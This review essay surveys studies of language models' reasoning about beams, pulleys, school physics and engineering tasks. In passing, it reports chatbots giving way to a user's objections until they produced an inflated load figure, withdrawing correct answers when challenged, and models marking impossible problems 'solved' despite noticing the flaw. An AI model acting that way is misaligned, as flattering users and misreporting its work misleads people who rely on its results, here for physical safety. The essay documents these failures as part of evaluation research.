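A steel pole set in the ground is also a cantilever. *A Forensic Analysis of LLM Math Errors*, a blog post from January 2026, reviews its writer's conversations with ChatGPT between March and May 2023. The writer was building an obstacle course for a child's birthday party and wanted to know how hard someone could pull on a rope at the top of a seven-foot pole before the pole bent. The finished poles bent almost immediately.

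A sideways pull *F* at height *L* produces a bending moment *FL* at the base. The resulting stress at the pipe's outer surface is *FLc*/*I*, where *c* is the distance from the centre line to that surface and *I* is the second moment of area of the pipe's cross-section. The pole bends permanently once this stress reaches the steel's yield strength, σ, so the largest safe pull is σ*I*/(*cL*). For this pipe with a firmly fixed base, the limit is between 140 and 194 pounds, depending on the steel. A swinging person or a base that gives way a little would lower this limit.

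One of ChatGPT's answers was 43 pounds, which the writer rejected as too low. ChatGPT then switched to Euler's formula, π²*EI*/*L*², and got 3,203 pounds. Euler's formula gives the load at which a slender column buckles when pressed along its length. A plastic ruler stood on end takes a fair push from above before it bows, but one finger can bend it sideways. The writer accepted the Euler figure because it seemed more like what steel should bear, though it is roughly 20 times what the pole can take from the side.

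The conversations also contained other kinds of mistakes. ChatGPT gave four values of *I* for the same pipe, ranging from 0.00378 to 0.543, when the correct value is 0.31. For a thicker pipe, it took *c* to be the wall thickness instead of the outer radius, which made *c* seven times too small and contributed to an answer of 51,857 pounds, or more than 23 tonnes. The writer, who is not a structural engineer and reviewed the old conversations with Claude's help, accepts some of the blame for asking about the pole's "breaking point", because steel bends long before it breaks.

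ChatGPT's choice of Euler's formula is better evidence about its understanding than its wildly wrong numbers. A calculator would have fixed the arithmetic, and a table of pipes would have supplied *I*. Looking up π²*EI*/*L*² or *PL*³/3*EI* would not have exposed the mistake, because ChatGPT had remembered both formulas correctly. The first applies when the load presses along the column, and the second when it hangs from the tip of the beam. Recognising whether those conditions are met requires understanding the physics. Someone who knows why *PL*³/3*EI* is true knows that the beam bends only between the wall and the load, and can therefore see that the outer half of the engineer's beam stays straight.

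The kinds of errors are also consistent with surface reproduction. A load at the tip is probably the most common cantilever exercise, and "critical load" and "failure" often appear near Euler's formula. A model that chose formulas by the words that usually appear near them would make these mistakes, but human beginners make them too.

In *We asked the new AI to do some simple rocket science*, a report for the US broadcaster NPR, Brumfiel (2023) had two rocket scientists judge ChatGPT's work. The chatbot could not reliably write down the rocket equation, which ties a rocket's gain in speed to its exhaust speed and the fraction of its mass that is fuel. It produced several versions, some better than others. This was a failure of recall, which later models have largely overcome. An image generator also drew engines with no opening for the hot gas to leave. In April 2025 Adam Karvonen asked leading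 models to plan the machining of a small brass part. Among other errors, their plans did not account for how a long thin part gripped at one end bends away from the cutting tool, as a cantilever beam bends under load.

### Counting pulleys

Robertson and Wolff, psychologists at Emory University, ran a controlled test of a similar skill in *LLM world models are mental* (2025). They asked models about pulley systems, which psychologists have long used to study how people picture machines at work. Without friction or stretching, mechanical advantage is the distance one pulls the rope divided by the distance the load moves. With a mechanical advantage of 2, a person needs half the force but pulls twice as much rope.

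A pulley fixed to the ceiling only changes the direction of the pull, so its mechanical advantage is 1. If the weight hangs from a pulley that rides on the rope, two lengths of rope share the load and the advantage is 2. More pulleys often mean a greater advantage, but an extra pulley that only redirects the rope adds nothing, so getting the answer right requires tracing the rope's path.

Robertson and Wolff drew pulley systems in TikZ, a language for describing diagrams in code, and gave the models the code instead of the picture. They started from ten systems with mechanical advantages from 1 to 5 and added redirecting pulleys to make 30 variants. They then varied the ceiling height, pulley size and rope thickness, none of which affects the mechanical advantage, to get 810 diagrams. Each diagram also contained unconnected parts as distractions. They gave each model every diagram five times.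 The models were GPT-4, GPT-4 Vision and Claude 3 Opus, tested in early 2024, and GPT-4o, tested in May 2025.

In the first study, the models had to estimate the mechanical advantage of pulley systems. In the second, they saw a working system next to the same parts placed at random and had to choose the one with the greater mechanical advantage. The third study replaced the random parts with a system whose rope and pulleys were connected but passed no force to the weight. By then, the exact versions of two models were no longer available.

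| Model | Exact advantage right (guessing: 20%) | Working system picked over a jumble (guessing: 50%) | Working system picked over a connected dud (guessing: 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.1% | 71.3% | 55.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 23.7% | 92.0% | 46.3% |
| GPT-4 | 23.4% | 80.1% | not tested |
| GPT-4 Vision | 23.1% | 79.2% | not tested |

The estimates in the first study were barely better than guesses, but they tended to rise with the true advantage, most clearly for GPT-4o. Robertson and Wolff used regression, a statistical method for separating the effects of several factors, to find out what influenced the estimates. The number of pulleys had the strongest influence on every model. With the number of pulleys held constant, the true advantage made no difference to Claude 3 Opus's estimates, and those of GPT-4 and GPT-4 Vision fell very slightly as it rose. Only GPT-4o's estimates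 still rose with the true advantage, and the number of pulleys affected them more than three times as strongly.

Robertson and Wolff conclude that the models were counting pulleys. Like the rules of thumb that models use to rank molecular shapes, this heuristic works to some extent, because systems with more pulleys usually have a greater mechanical advantage. The models also mostly ignored rope thickness and ceiling height. But the evidence for counting is a tendency in the averages. All the features together explained only about 4 per cent of the variation in the individual answers of Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Vision, against 35 per cent for GPT-4o, so most of the answers from Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Vision were closer to noise than to a rule.

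The second study gave the best results, but the models' explanations were poor. GPT-4 chose one working system and explained that it had more pulleys and a longer rope. Both systems had three pulleys, and the length of the rope is irrelevant. Robertson and Wolff suggest that the models had some internal representation of how the parts fitted together that their explanations did not reflect. A simpler possibility is that the code for randomly placed parts contains clues, such as odd coordinates, that a model can detect without working out any forces.

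The third study removed that clue, and the models' average accuracy fell to 50.8 per cent. GPT-4o scored 55.3 per cent, slightly better than chance would predict, but its scores did not agree when the working system changed sides. The study showed each pair both ways round, and a model that understood a pair should choose correctly in either arrangement.

A model might have failed here because it did not understand how a rope transmits force, or because it could not reconstruct the layout from lines of coordinates, a reading error much like those models make with diagrams in school physics. Robertson and Wolff did not ask the models to trace the rope, so their results can't distinguish between these explanations. They also had no group of people working from the same code for comparison. They kept the diagrams private to prevent contamination, but acknowledge that similar ones may have been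 in the training data. The results do show that these models, the latest of them from November 2024, could not use the one feature that decides whether a pulley system works.

### What a published failure is worth

An expert who knows the textbooks can recognise where a wrong formula in the beam posts came from, which the pulley study's percentages cannot reveal. But the posts don't show how often such errors happen, because each trial was one conversation, and ChatGPT's replies to the pole question varied from 43 pounds to thousands. Nobody can repeat the 2025 beam trials exactly, because they ran on free accounts and the posts don't name the precise model. Even Robertson and Wolff, who used dated versions of their models, could not rerun all of them a year later.

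Selection is a bigger problem. People rarely write blog posts about a chatbot getting a beam right, so published failures are little help in estimating the failure rate. Dr. Drang acknowledged in the first post having expected ChatGPT to do poorly. What the user says also affects the chatbot's later answers. The pole's builder kept objecting to low numbers until the chatbot gave a high one. Similarly, an engineer who insists that a correct answer needs explaining may prompt the model to withdraw it, as happened twice with the beam.

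In *Investigating LLM's Problem Solving Capability*, Culleton and Chang (2026) tested ChatGPT-5 on statics, the study of forces on things that stay still. It solved all 25 questions as text, 17 when the researchers turned them into diagrams and 15 when they also changed the numbers. But ChatGPT had written the questions, and the researchers had chosen ones it could answer, so the perfect score is weak evidence of its ability. Changing the numbers lowered the score by only two questions, and on the hardest group it raised the score from 40 to 60 per cent.

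### Engineering tests in 2026

Newer models do far better on beams. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it*, Yang and Wang (2026) tested 14 models, without tools, on mechanics problems in September and October 2026. Two independent methods of calculation had to agree on every reference answer to one part in a million. Four models (GPT-6-Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Fable 5.1) solved all 52 standard problems, including thermal buckling of a column. The best current models can almost certainly choose the right formula for textbook problems.

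Yang and Wang then wrote 25 harder problems in which two kinds of behaviour interact, so that the textbook shortcut for either one gives a wrong answer. In one, a beam lies on ground that can push up on it but not pull it down, so a heavy load near one end may lift the other. GPT-6-Astra solved all 25 in each of three runs. Claude Sonnet 5 solved 13, and seven of its 12 wrong answers matched ones the researchers had worked out beforehand using a shortcut. Sonnet 5 thus still makes the error from the 2023 posts, but on harder problems. However, Yang and Wang chose the types of problem partly because Sonnet 5 had failed at them, so its score probably understates its ability.

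They also made 30 pairs of problems. In each pair, one problem was sound and the other had one fact changed to make it impossible. In the impossible version of the problem about the beam on the ground, a gauge shows the left end 2.84 millimetres down, although the loads would lift it by 3.49 millimetres. GPT-6-Astra pointed out the contradiction and reported that it could not solve the problem. Fable 5.1 also noted the contradiction, but worked out an answer without the gauge reading and marked the problem "solved". Sonnet 5 took the reading as proof that the end had stayed on the ground, and the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 based its whole answer on the reading.

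GPT-6-Astra, GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 rejected all 30 impossible problems, while Claude Opus 4.8 rejected 7, Sonnet 5 rejected 3 and Haiku 4.5 rejected 2. GPT-5.5 solved fewer of the hard problems than Opus 4.8 (16 to 19) but rejected more of the impossible ones (28 to 7). Checking whether a situation can exist seems to be partly a separate skill from calculating what happens in it, or at least a separate habit.

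Some of the difference came from how the models reported their answers. Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5 missed 12 impossible problems between them, but all 12 replies mentioned the flaw, and in 11 the model had answered a corrected version of the problem. An engineer reading the reply would notice the flaw, but software that read only the word "solved" would not. When the form offered "flawed" as an option and asked for the type of defect, both Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 rejected all 30. However, Opus 4.8 then solved only 19 of the sound twins, down from 24.

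Yang and Wang's repeat runs show that a single trial can be misleading. Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 of the impossible problems in three runs, then only 12 in a fourth, with the same prompts and nominally the same model. Either the service had changed without notice or the model's results vary more than the first three runs showed.

The closest successor to the pulley study is *MechReasoner* (2026), which uses a simulator to generate 1,120 questions about how the parts of a mechanism affect one another. GPT-5.5 answered 60.9 per cent correctly, compared with 32.2 per cent for OpenAI's older o3 and 5.2 per cent for GPT-4.1. In all six types of question, GPT-5.5 scored between 20 and 75 percentage points lower on the most complex mechanisms than on the simplest. Its accuracy was nearly 80 per cent on questions about whether the states of a mechanism were consistent, but 23 per cent on a group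 of questions about necessity.

A language model can also write a simulation instead of reasoning in words. In *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry*, Gerstmayr and Weyrer (2026) had LLMs turn written descriptions of machines into computer models, which a program compared with an expert's version. The 84 types of task range from rigid parts with joints to flexible parts whose exact shape the LLM must also generate. The results showed rapid improvement, but the LLMs still made errors. Once the LLM has described the parts and joints correctly, the simulator calculates the forces. The LLM must still describe how the parts connect, which the 2024 models could not do for pulleys, but here it works from text written for the purpose instead of coordinates.

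The leading models now score close to the maximum on question-and-answer tests in engineering. *Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark* (2026) found that they performed at a near-expert level in nine fields of engineering, while small models failed much more often. *EngiBench* (2026) reported that small changes to a problem lowered accuracy and that models did much worse than people on its most open-ended tasks.

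*PLE*, short for Physical-Engineering's Last Exam (Han, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), is a much harder test that Google researchers published in October 2026. It gave 14 models 85 jobs of the kind engineering firms bill for, such as sizing the cables of a building or routing pipes through a ceiling without collisions. The models worked as agents that could open files and run code, and each job came with an average of 61 project documents, some of them out of date. For 44 jobs, practising engineers wrote lists of checks and an AI judge applied them. For the rest, mostly design work, a program did most of the marking, and engineers reviewed the tasks.

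Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with 50.6 per cent, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 48.3. Opus 5.5 averaged 69.9 per cent in civil engineering, 50.7 in electrical, 46.6 in structural and 40.5 in mechanical. Opus 5.5 was also the AI judge. When Gemini 4 Argon re-marked Opus 5.5's work, the two judges agreed on 95.5 per cent of the checks, and Gemini's scores averaged 1.3 points higher.

A score of 50.6 per cent does not mean that the model can do half of an engineer's job. On most of the design tasks, a design that meets every requirement but makes no attempt to save money gets only 40 per cent, because the remaining marks are for lower cost or better performance. The researchers also made many of the tasks harder until Claude Opus 5 could no longer do well on them. Still, the results point to a real weakness. On the design tasks, Opus 5.5's work met 91 per cent of the requirements on average, but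 only 41 per cent of the items it delivered met every requirement essential to safety or to the design working at all. A model can miss such a requirement by misjudging a load or by overlooking a clause in one of the 61 documents, and the score does not show which happened.

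## School physics concepts in words, grids and diagrams

An engineering task requires so many skills that a low score is weak evidence about any one of them. School physics allows cleaner comparisons because a tester can ask about a single concept, such as gravity, in words, in a grid of squares and in a diagram.

### Gravity in coloured squares

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) made this kind of comparison in *The Stochastic Parrot on LLM's Shoulder*. Bender, who devised the octopus story with Koller, coined "stochastic parrot" with other co-authors in 2021 to describe a system that repeats words because they often occur together, without understanding them. The 2025 paper's test, PhysiCo, covers 52 high-school physics concepts, including buoyancy, inertia and refraction.

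The models did well when the concepts were presented in words. The researchers took definitions from Wikipedia, blanked out the concept's name and obvious clues (such as "Isaac Newton" for gravity), and asked models to pick the concept from four options. GPT-3.5 was right 97 per cent of the time and GPT-4 95 per cent. Both could also write their own descriptions of the concepts, and human judges found no factual errors in them.

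The other part uses a format from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a collection of puzzles by the AI researcher François Chollet. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, one before and one after some change. A PhysiCo item has three such pairs, which an annotator drew to illustrate one aspect of a concept. For gravity, the aspects include two bodies attracting each other, motion down a slope, an orbit, and an apple falling from a tree. A made-up pair for the apple might look like this, with 0 for black, 2 for red, 3 for green and 9 for brown:

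| Before | After |
|---|---|
| 3 3 3 3 3 | 3 3 3 3 3 |
| 3 3 3 3 3 | 3 3 3 3 3 |
| 0 0 9 0 2 | 0 0 9 0 0 |
| 0 0 9 0 0 | 0 0 9 0 0 |
| 0 0 9 0 0 | 0 0 9 0 2 |

A text-only model receives the digits and the colour code, and a model that accepts images receives a picture of the coloured squares. The model has to choose which of four concepts, for example gravity, reflection, diffusion and electricity, the pattern could stand for in the physical world. The researchers avoided options that would also fit, so magnetism never appears beside gravity. To answer, a solver has to notice that only the red square moved, and that it went straight down and stopped at the bottom. Some gravity items are much harder. One shows gravity weakening with the square of the distance, and another shows the parabola followed by an object that keeps moving sideways as it falls.

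The researchers also collected 200 ordinary ARC puzzles that reminded annotators of a physical concept. The link to physics is more subjective in these puzzles, because nobody designed them to show it. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the models saw the grids as images.

| Solver | Grids drawn to show a concept | ARC puzzles that resemble one |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25.0 | 25.0 |
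| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 45.2 | 36.5 |
| o1 (December 2024) | 42.5 | 34.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (December 2024) | 43.2 | 36.8 |
| People | 89.5 | 77.8 |

The models scored 41 to 47 points below human annotators, who had a college-level education, had not helped design the test, and could look up unfamiliar concepts.

Two models that read the grids as digits did better on some of the tests. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 46.5 per cent on the drawn grids. DeepSeek-R1 scored 55 per cent on the ARC puzzles but only 29.5 per cent on the drawn grids. Yu and colleagues found that R1 tried to work out an exact rule for turning each "before" grid into its "after" grid. ARC puzzles have such rules, but sketches of things like a falling apple often don't. R1's low score on the drawn grids is therefore partly due to treating them like ARC puzzles.

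### Whether the grids were the problem

Language models train on far more prose than grids, so they might know the physics but struggle with the format, as the 2024 models may have done with the code for pulley diagrams. Yu and colleagues tried to rule this out. They showed GPT-4o 60 pairs of grids and asked it to describe the objects and what had changed. Judges marked 86.7 per cent of its answers correct, and an answer had to get shape, colour and position all right to count. The researchers also gave GPT-4 solved examples about other concepts, which should have made the format more familiar, but its score on a second batch of drawn grids fell from 41.3 per cent to 39.5 with three examples and 32.8 with nine. Fine-tuning, or further training on a narrow set of data, did not help two small open models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, even when the data were the ARC puzzles themselves. Yu and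 colleagues conclude that the models struggle because they lack a deep understanding of the concepts, not because of the format.

These controls are weaker than they look. Mistral and Llama were only guessing before the extra training, so their failure to improve is little evidence about stronger models. GPT-4o's 86.7 per cent is a good score for one pair of grids, but each item has three pairs. If its misreadings were random, it would read all three correctly in about 65 per cent of items. If it matched people on those items and guessed on the rest, it would score about 67 per cent. It actually scored 45 per cent, and people scored 90. On these assumptions, misreading could explain about half of the gap. The true share is probably smaller, because misreading one pair need not reduce GPT-4o to guessing.

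The results for individual concepts also suggest that the format affects the scores. In the second batch, GPT-4o, looking at images, got every buoyancy item right in all three runs but only 7 per cent of the inertia items. GPT-4, reading digits, got 80 per cent on inertia and 43 per cent on buoyancy. Some sketches are probably easier to recognise as pictures and others as rows of numbers, since GPT-4o is unlikely to understand buoyancy perfectly and inertia hardly at all. However, each concept had only ten items, and the two models differ in more than how they read the grids.

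PhysiCo also tests something narrower than applying a concept, because the solver has to guess what an annotator had in mind. People who learned from the same textbook drawings have an advantage. The ARC puzzles depended so much on personal association that people rejected all four options about 10 per cent of the time in a subset the researchers examined.

These objections do not undermine the comparison between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The two models did equally well on definitions, but on the second batch of drawn grids GPT-4 scored 41 per cent and GPT-3.5 did no better than guessing. There was a clear difference in their abilities that did not show up in the test in words.

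### Grid puzzles for newer models

There seems to be no published PhysiCo score for any model released after January 2025. The nearest recent test is in *ARCANA* (Chen, Wang and Wang, 2026), which has 200 grid puzzles based on real things, from buoyancy, gears and levers to cats and fireworks. The solver has to produce the "after" grid instead of choosing a label. In one puzzle, teal squares are ice, red squares are hot water and blue squares are cold water. Someone who thinks of melting will quickly see that ice melts only where it touches hot water, and that the number of blue squares at the end equals the number of ice and hot water squares combined.

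GPT-5.2 solved 48 per cent of the *ARCANA* puzzles, Gemini 3 Pro solved 29 per cent, Grok 4.1 Fast 19 per cent and Claude Opus 4.5 7 per cent. Undergraduates got 58 per cent of their answers right. The comparison favours the models, because each had 12 attempts at a puzzle and each person had one. The models also ran at their default reasoning settings, which differ between companies, so the ranking among them means little. The 10-point gap between GPT-5.2 and the undergraduates is not clear evidence of progress from PhysiCo's 40-point gap, because the tasks differ and many *ARCANA* puzzles were hard for people too.

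Chen, Wang and Wang acknowledge that *ARCANA* does not test physics. The melting puzzles require counting squares, not understanding density. Another puzzle is based on Kepler's second law, that the line from the Sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. A solver who has never heard of Kepler can get it right by noticing that a purple patch stays the same size, though only one of the six people who tried it succeeded.

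Recent models still make many mistakes on grid puzzles that involve no physics. For *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 puzzles about ideas such as "inside and outside" and "above and below". Qwen3.5-27B did best of the open models they tested, getting 63.5 per cent of the test grids right. It got only 33 per cent right on puzzles about counting, which the melting puzzle also requires. Each puzzle had ten test grids, and even the best model solved all ten in fewer than 24 per cent of puzzles. If successes fell at random, a model that got 63.5 per cent of the grids right would solve all ten only about 1 per cent of the time. The successes are therefore concentrated in certain puzzles, as they would be if a model had found the right rule for some puzzles and only part of it for others.

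### What a correct definition proves

GPT-4o could describe gravity but often failed to recognise it in a sketch. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) give a formal account of this kind of gap in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, named after Potemkin villages, which were façades built to look like real villages.

Let *X* be the set of all statements and examples that bear on a concept. An interpretation of the concept is a function *f* that marks each member of *X* as valid (1) or invalid (0), and the correct interpretation is *f*\*. People misunderstand a concept in a limited number of ways. If *F*ₕ is the set of all the interpretations that people hold, an examiner needs only a set of questions *S* such that

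if *f* is in *F*ₕ and *f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *f* = *f*\*.

The researchers call the smallest such set a keystone. Suppose people misunderstand water pressure in only two ways: they think it depends on how much water the tank holds, or that it acts only downwards. A keystone could then consist of one question comparing a wide tank with a narrow one and another about the tank's side wall. A student who gets both right has neither misconception, so they must understand water pressure.

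The argument fails if a language model can get pressure wrong in ways that no person does. A model might answer both questions correctly and still predict that the pressure changes when someone paints the tank red. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, in which a model passes the keystone but interprets the concept wrongly. An exam designed for people is a valid test of models only if models go wrong in the same ways as people.

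The researchers then measured how often models failed to use concepts they had defined correctly. They tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literary techniques, game theory and psychological biases, none from physics. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. Each model then had to use the concepts it had defined correctly, by sorting examples from non-examples, writing examples on request, and editing an example so that it did or did not fit the concept.

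The published failure rates are 0.55 for sorting and 0.40 for both writing and editing. The researchers doubled the sorting rate so that 1 would stand for guessing, which means the models sorted about 28 per cent of the examples wrongly. The other two rates are the shares of wrong answers. In one case, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that it didn't.

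A model could fail like this because it has a consistent but mistaken idea of the concept, or because it has no stable idea of it. To find out which, Mancoridis and colleagues asked models to write an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked them in a separate query whether it was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 32 per cent of cases, DeepSeek-R1 in 2 per cent and o3-mini in between 1 and 2 per cent. Yet R1 was no better than the other models at using concepts correctly, and it got about half of the editing tasks wrong. R1's failures seem to come from a more settled idea than GPT-4o's, so they may be closer to a student's misconceptions.

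They also ran an automatic version in which models wrote new questions on a concept, answered them and marked their own answers. The marks were wrong in 31 per cent of cases. The researchers call this a lower bound on potemkins because a model may also mark its own mistakes as correct. But the figure also includes arithmetic slips, so it is a lower bound on errors, only some of which are misunderstandings.

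A bigger weakness is that Mancoridis and colleagues didn't give the tasks to people. They use examples to argue that nobody who understood the concepts would make these mistakes. That is probably right for rhyme schemes, but plenty of people can state a physics law and then misapply it, so a correct definition doesn't establish understanding even in students.

Later models show a different weakness with definitions. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) altered definitions of software terms and asked models whether they were correct. In 78 cases, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, both with reasoning switched on, accepted an altered definition that at least one model without reasoning rejected. One definition described a standby component that takes over when a failure occurs, but left out that the failure has to be in the main component.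 GPT-5.2 restated the definition with the missing part restored and marked it correct. This is nearly the reverse of potemkin understanding, since the model knew the concept but failed to check the actual words, a mistake human proofreaders also make.

### Tests built from students' mistakes

Physics teachers have long used concept inventories, which test understanding better than asking for definitions does. A concept inventory is a multiple-choice test of a small set of ideas, and its wrong options usually come from research into what students actually believe (*Evaluating the Force Concept Inventory for different student groups*, 2015). A student who answers the questions correctly therefore probably understands the ideas. The best-known inventory is the Force Concept Inventory, which Hestenes, Wells and Swackhamer published in 1992. It has 30 questions about force and motion, and teachers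 often give it before and after a course to measure how much students learned. *Educational data augmentation in physics education research using ChatGPT* (2023) notes that few students fully grasp the concept of force even after a traditional course.

One mistaken belief the inventory tests for is that an object always moves in the direction of the latest push. If a puck is sliding east and someone knocks it north, it will travel north-east, because the push adds to the motion it already has. Many beginners expect it to go straight north. Some also expect it to turn east again when the push ends, as if the original motion had been stored.

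Kortemeyer (2023), in *Could an Artificial-Intelligence agent pass an introductory physics course?*, gave the inventory to the January 2023 version of ChatGPT. It couldn't see images, so Kortemeyer described the drawings in words, as one would for a blind student. ChatGPT got 18 questions right, or 60 per cent, the score physics educators suggest as the threshold for beginning to think in Newton's terms. Four of its 12 mistakes came from the beliefs about pushes. In two more, it assumed that an active object exerts a greater force than a passive one, which contradicts Newton's third law. In a mistake less like a student's, ChatGPT chose the right method for comparing the speeds of two blocks, but its list of the distances one block had covered left out the only step in which both blocks moved equally far.

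ChatGPT may have made errors like a student's because it reasoned as beginners do, or because it had learned from many pages on which beginners explain their reasoning. It may also have seen the inventory itself, which has been in use for decades. To check for this, Kortemeyer rewrote the last question with a new scenario and reordered the answers. ChatGPT still got it right, but one question is a weak check.

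Scores then rose quickly. GPT-4 scored above 80 per cent on the same inventory in 2023. *Multilingual Performance of a Multimodal Artificial Intelligence System* (2025) tested GPT-4o on 54 inventories in 35 languages. In such tests, GPT-4o usually beat the average student but had trouble with questions that depended on a picture. All these inventories had been public for years, so some of the improvement may be due to their questions appearing in the training data.

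### An inventory that models had not seen

Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* by using the Classical Relativity Concept Inventory, which some of them had helped to develop at the University of Trento. Neither its questions nor its answers had appeared online when they ran their tests, between 20 December 2025 and 10 January 2026. The 21 questions are about how motion looks to different observers, for example from a moving boat, an accelerating train or a falling box. They cover standard textbook physics, but the scenes, drawings and wrong options are new.

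The researchers gave a screenshot of each question 30 times to each of three models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, and collected 1,890 answers. The prompt told the model to describe the picture, then reason about the physics, then choose an option. The researchers marked every answer, including the correct ones, on whether the description was right, the physics was right, and the chosen option followed from what the model had written. Two people marked a trial batch of 180 answers and agreed on 538 of 540 marks, and one person marked the remaining answers.

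Gemini 3 Flash averaged 97 per cent on the test, Gemini 3 Pro 89 and GPT-5.2 73. The 267 first-year physics students who took it after their course averaged 62. The researchers switched off GPT-5.2's reasoning so that they could fix its temperature, while both Gemini models reasoned by default. With reasoning on, GPT-5.2 scored between 85 and 86 per cent. All three models answered 11 of the questions correctly nearly every time, which is hard to explain by contamination.

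The wrong answers were concentrated on a few questions. One shows Alice on a moving boat and a drone flying at right angles to the boat's course. It is about the drone's speed as Alice sees it. Seen from the boat, the drone also drifts backwards at the boat's speed. If the drone flies at 8 metres per second and the boat moves at 6, Alice sees the drone move at √(8² + 6²), or 10 metres per second. The drone looks faster from the boat than from the shore, whatever the numbers. About 85 per cent of the students got this right. GPT-5.2 got it wrong in all 30 runs, each time choosing the option that the speed depends on the numbers.

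GPT-5.2 got this question wrong because it misread the drawing. In its written descriptions, the drone flies partly along the boat's course, probably because the drawing is in perspective. The answer would then depend on the numbers, since a drone flying in almost the same direction as the boat can look very slow from it. GPT-5.2's answer was therefore correct for the situation it described. Turning reasoning on barely helped, and its score on this question stayed near zero at every setting.

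Other errors were in the physics. In another question, a pendulum on a rigid rod is swinging when its support goes into free fall. Seen from the falling support, gravity has vanished, so the bob keeps circling at a constant speed. GPT-5.2 described the picture correctly, but in 12 of 30 runs it argued that the circling couldn't last and that the bob would move in a straight line, then chose "parabolic motion" as the nearest option. With reasoning on, it was right every time. Reasoning also raised its accuracy on a question about orbits, from 43 per cent to more than 90.

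Most errors by all three models came from misreading pictures. Misreading caused every wrong answer from Gemini 3 Flash, and Gemini 3 Pro made physics errors on only two questions, always along with a misreading. GPT-5.2 failed one question because of its wording, which fits neither category. The question asked for the acceleration of a body in a frame fixed to it, which is zero because a body doesn't move relative to itself. The English translation called the frame "comoving", and GPT-5.2 was right in one of 30 runs. When the researchers changed the word to "attached", it was right 80 per cent of the time. It had taken "comoving" in a technical sense, as a frame that matches the body's speed only for an instant.

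### How firm the line between seeing and physics is

The division between errors of seeing and errors of physics is based on what the models wrote, which may not show how they reached their answers, as with the chatbots' beam derivations. The division is least clear in two questions about water in a box sliding down a slope. The water's surface settles at right angles to effective gravity, the combined effect of gravity and the box's acceleration. On a frictionless slope, the surface is parallel to the slope. Friction tilts it back towards the horizontal by an angle whose tangent is the coefficient of friction, so on a 30-degree slope with a coefficient of 0.2, the surface is at about 19 degrees to the horizontal.

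The models' descriptions of these pictures were often too vague to mark, so the coders used the models' later reasoning about the physics to judge whether they had read the pictures correctly. A model that misunderstood how the water tilts could therefore appear to have misread the drawing. The coders attributed most of GPT-5.2's errors on the frictionless slope to misreading the picture, yet its score rose from 7 to 90 per cent when it had more time to reason about the same picture. The extra reasoning may have led it to check the drawing again, or some of its errors may have come from misunderstanding the physics.

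Friction made the question hard for all three models. Gemini 3 Flash got it right in 57 per cent of runs, Gemini 3 Pro in 33 per cent and GPT-5.2 in one run out of 30. GPT-5.2's one correct answer was luck, because it had concluded that the surface would be steeper than the slope itself, which is impossible, and then misread the options and chose the correct one.

Tufino and colleagues found that each model usually repeated the same wrong option on a question, while students' mistakes were more varied. This is partly due to the study's design, since one model answering 30 times should be more uniform than 267 different people answering once, and nobody knows how one student would do over 30 fresh attempts. The wrong options the models chose are more informative. GPT-5.2 made mistakes on 11 questions, and its most common wrong option matched the students' on only four. It matched on none of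 the five questions GPT-5.2 got wrong most often. So its mistakes were mostly not student misconceptions, unlike many of ChatGPT's in 2023.

Tests with no physics in them support the view that these models see poorly. On BabyVision-Mini, a test of basic visual skills, GPT-5.2 scored about 20 per cent and Gemini 3 Pro about 45, according to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily*. Three-year-olds averaged about 40 per cent and six-year-olds about 65. Supplying the physics doesn't seem to help much. *PhysicsMind* (2026) gave GPT-5 picture questions about centres of mass, levers and Newton's first law. With a prompt built around the relevant law, GPT-5 did worse on all three topics than when it answered directly, falling from 70 to 50 per cent on centres of mass. Each topic had only about 40 questions, and the other two drops were small, but a model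 that lacked only the law should have improved.

When a model gets a picture question wrong, we can't always tell whether it misread the picture or got the physics wrong. In Epoch AI's Visual Physics Comprehension Test (*VPCT*), a ball rolls down a few ramps and the solver says which of three buckets it lands in. Three volunteers got all 100 pictures right. A model that picks the wrong bucket may have misjudged where a ramp ends or which way the ball will roll. Giving the model the same problem in words as well would separate the two errors. In the one such comparison on statics, by Culleton and Chang, ChatGPT-5 did worse with diagrams. Tufino and colleagues used only screenshots.

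Models may also misread a picture because they rely on memorised facts. QuantiPhy tests whether models can work out physical quantities from what they see. Its senior researcher, Ehsan Adeli, says in Stanford HAI's *AI Can't Do Physics Well* that his team thinks models use memorised facts about the world when they should be reasoning from the image and the text. Gemini 3 Pro did something similar in four of its 30 answers about the drone and the boat. It misread the drone's direction and then added that boats are generally slower than drones, which wasn't in the question.

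## Reasoning in invented worlds with different laws of motion

Gemini 3 Pro's remark that boats are generally slower than drones was a recalled fact, irrelevant to the question. Counterfactual physics, which uses invented laws, makes this kind of slip easier to detect. In May 2026, for a project called PhysLit (short for "physics literacy"), Dong Zhang tested three leading models of the time, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in three worlds whose laws differ from the textbook ones.

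Zhang gave the models descriptions of what happens without stating the laws. The models had to infer the laws by induction, reasoning from particular cases to a general rule, and then use the rules they had found.

### Four stages in separate sessions

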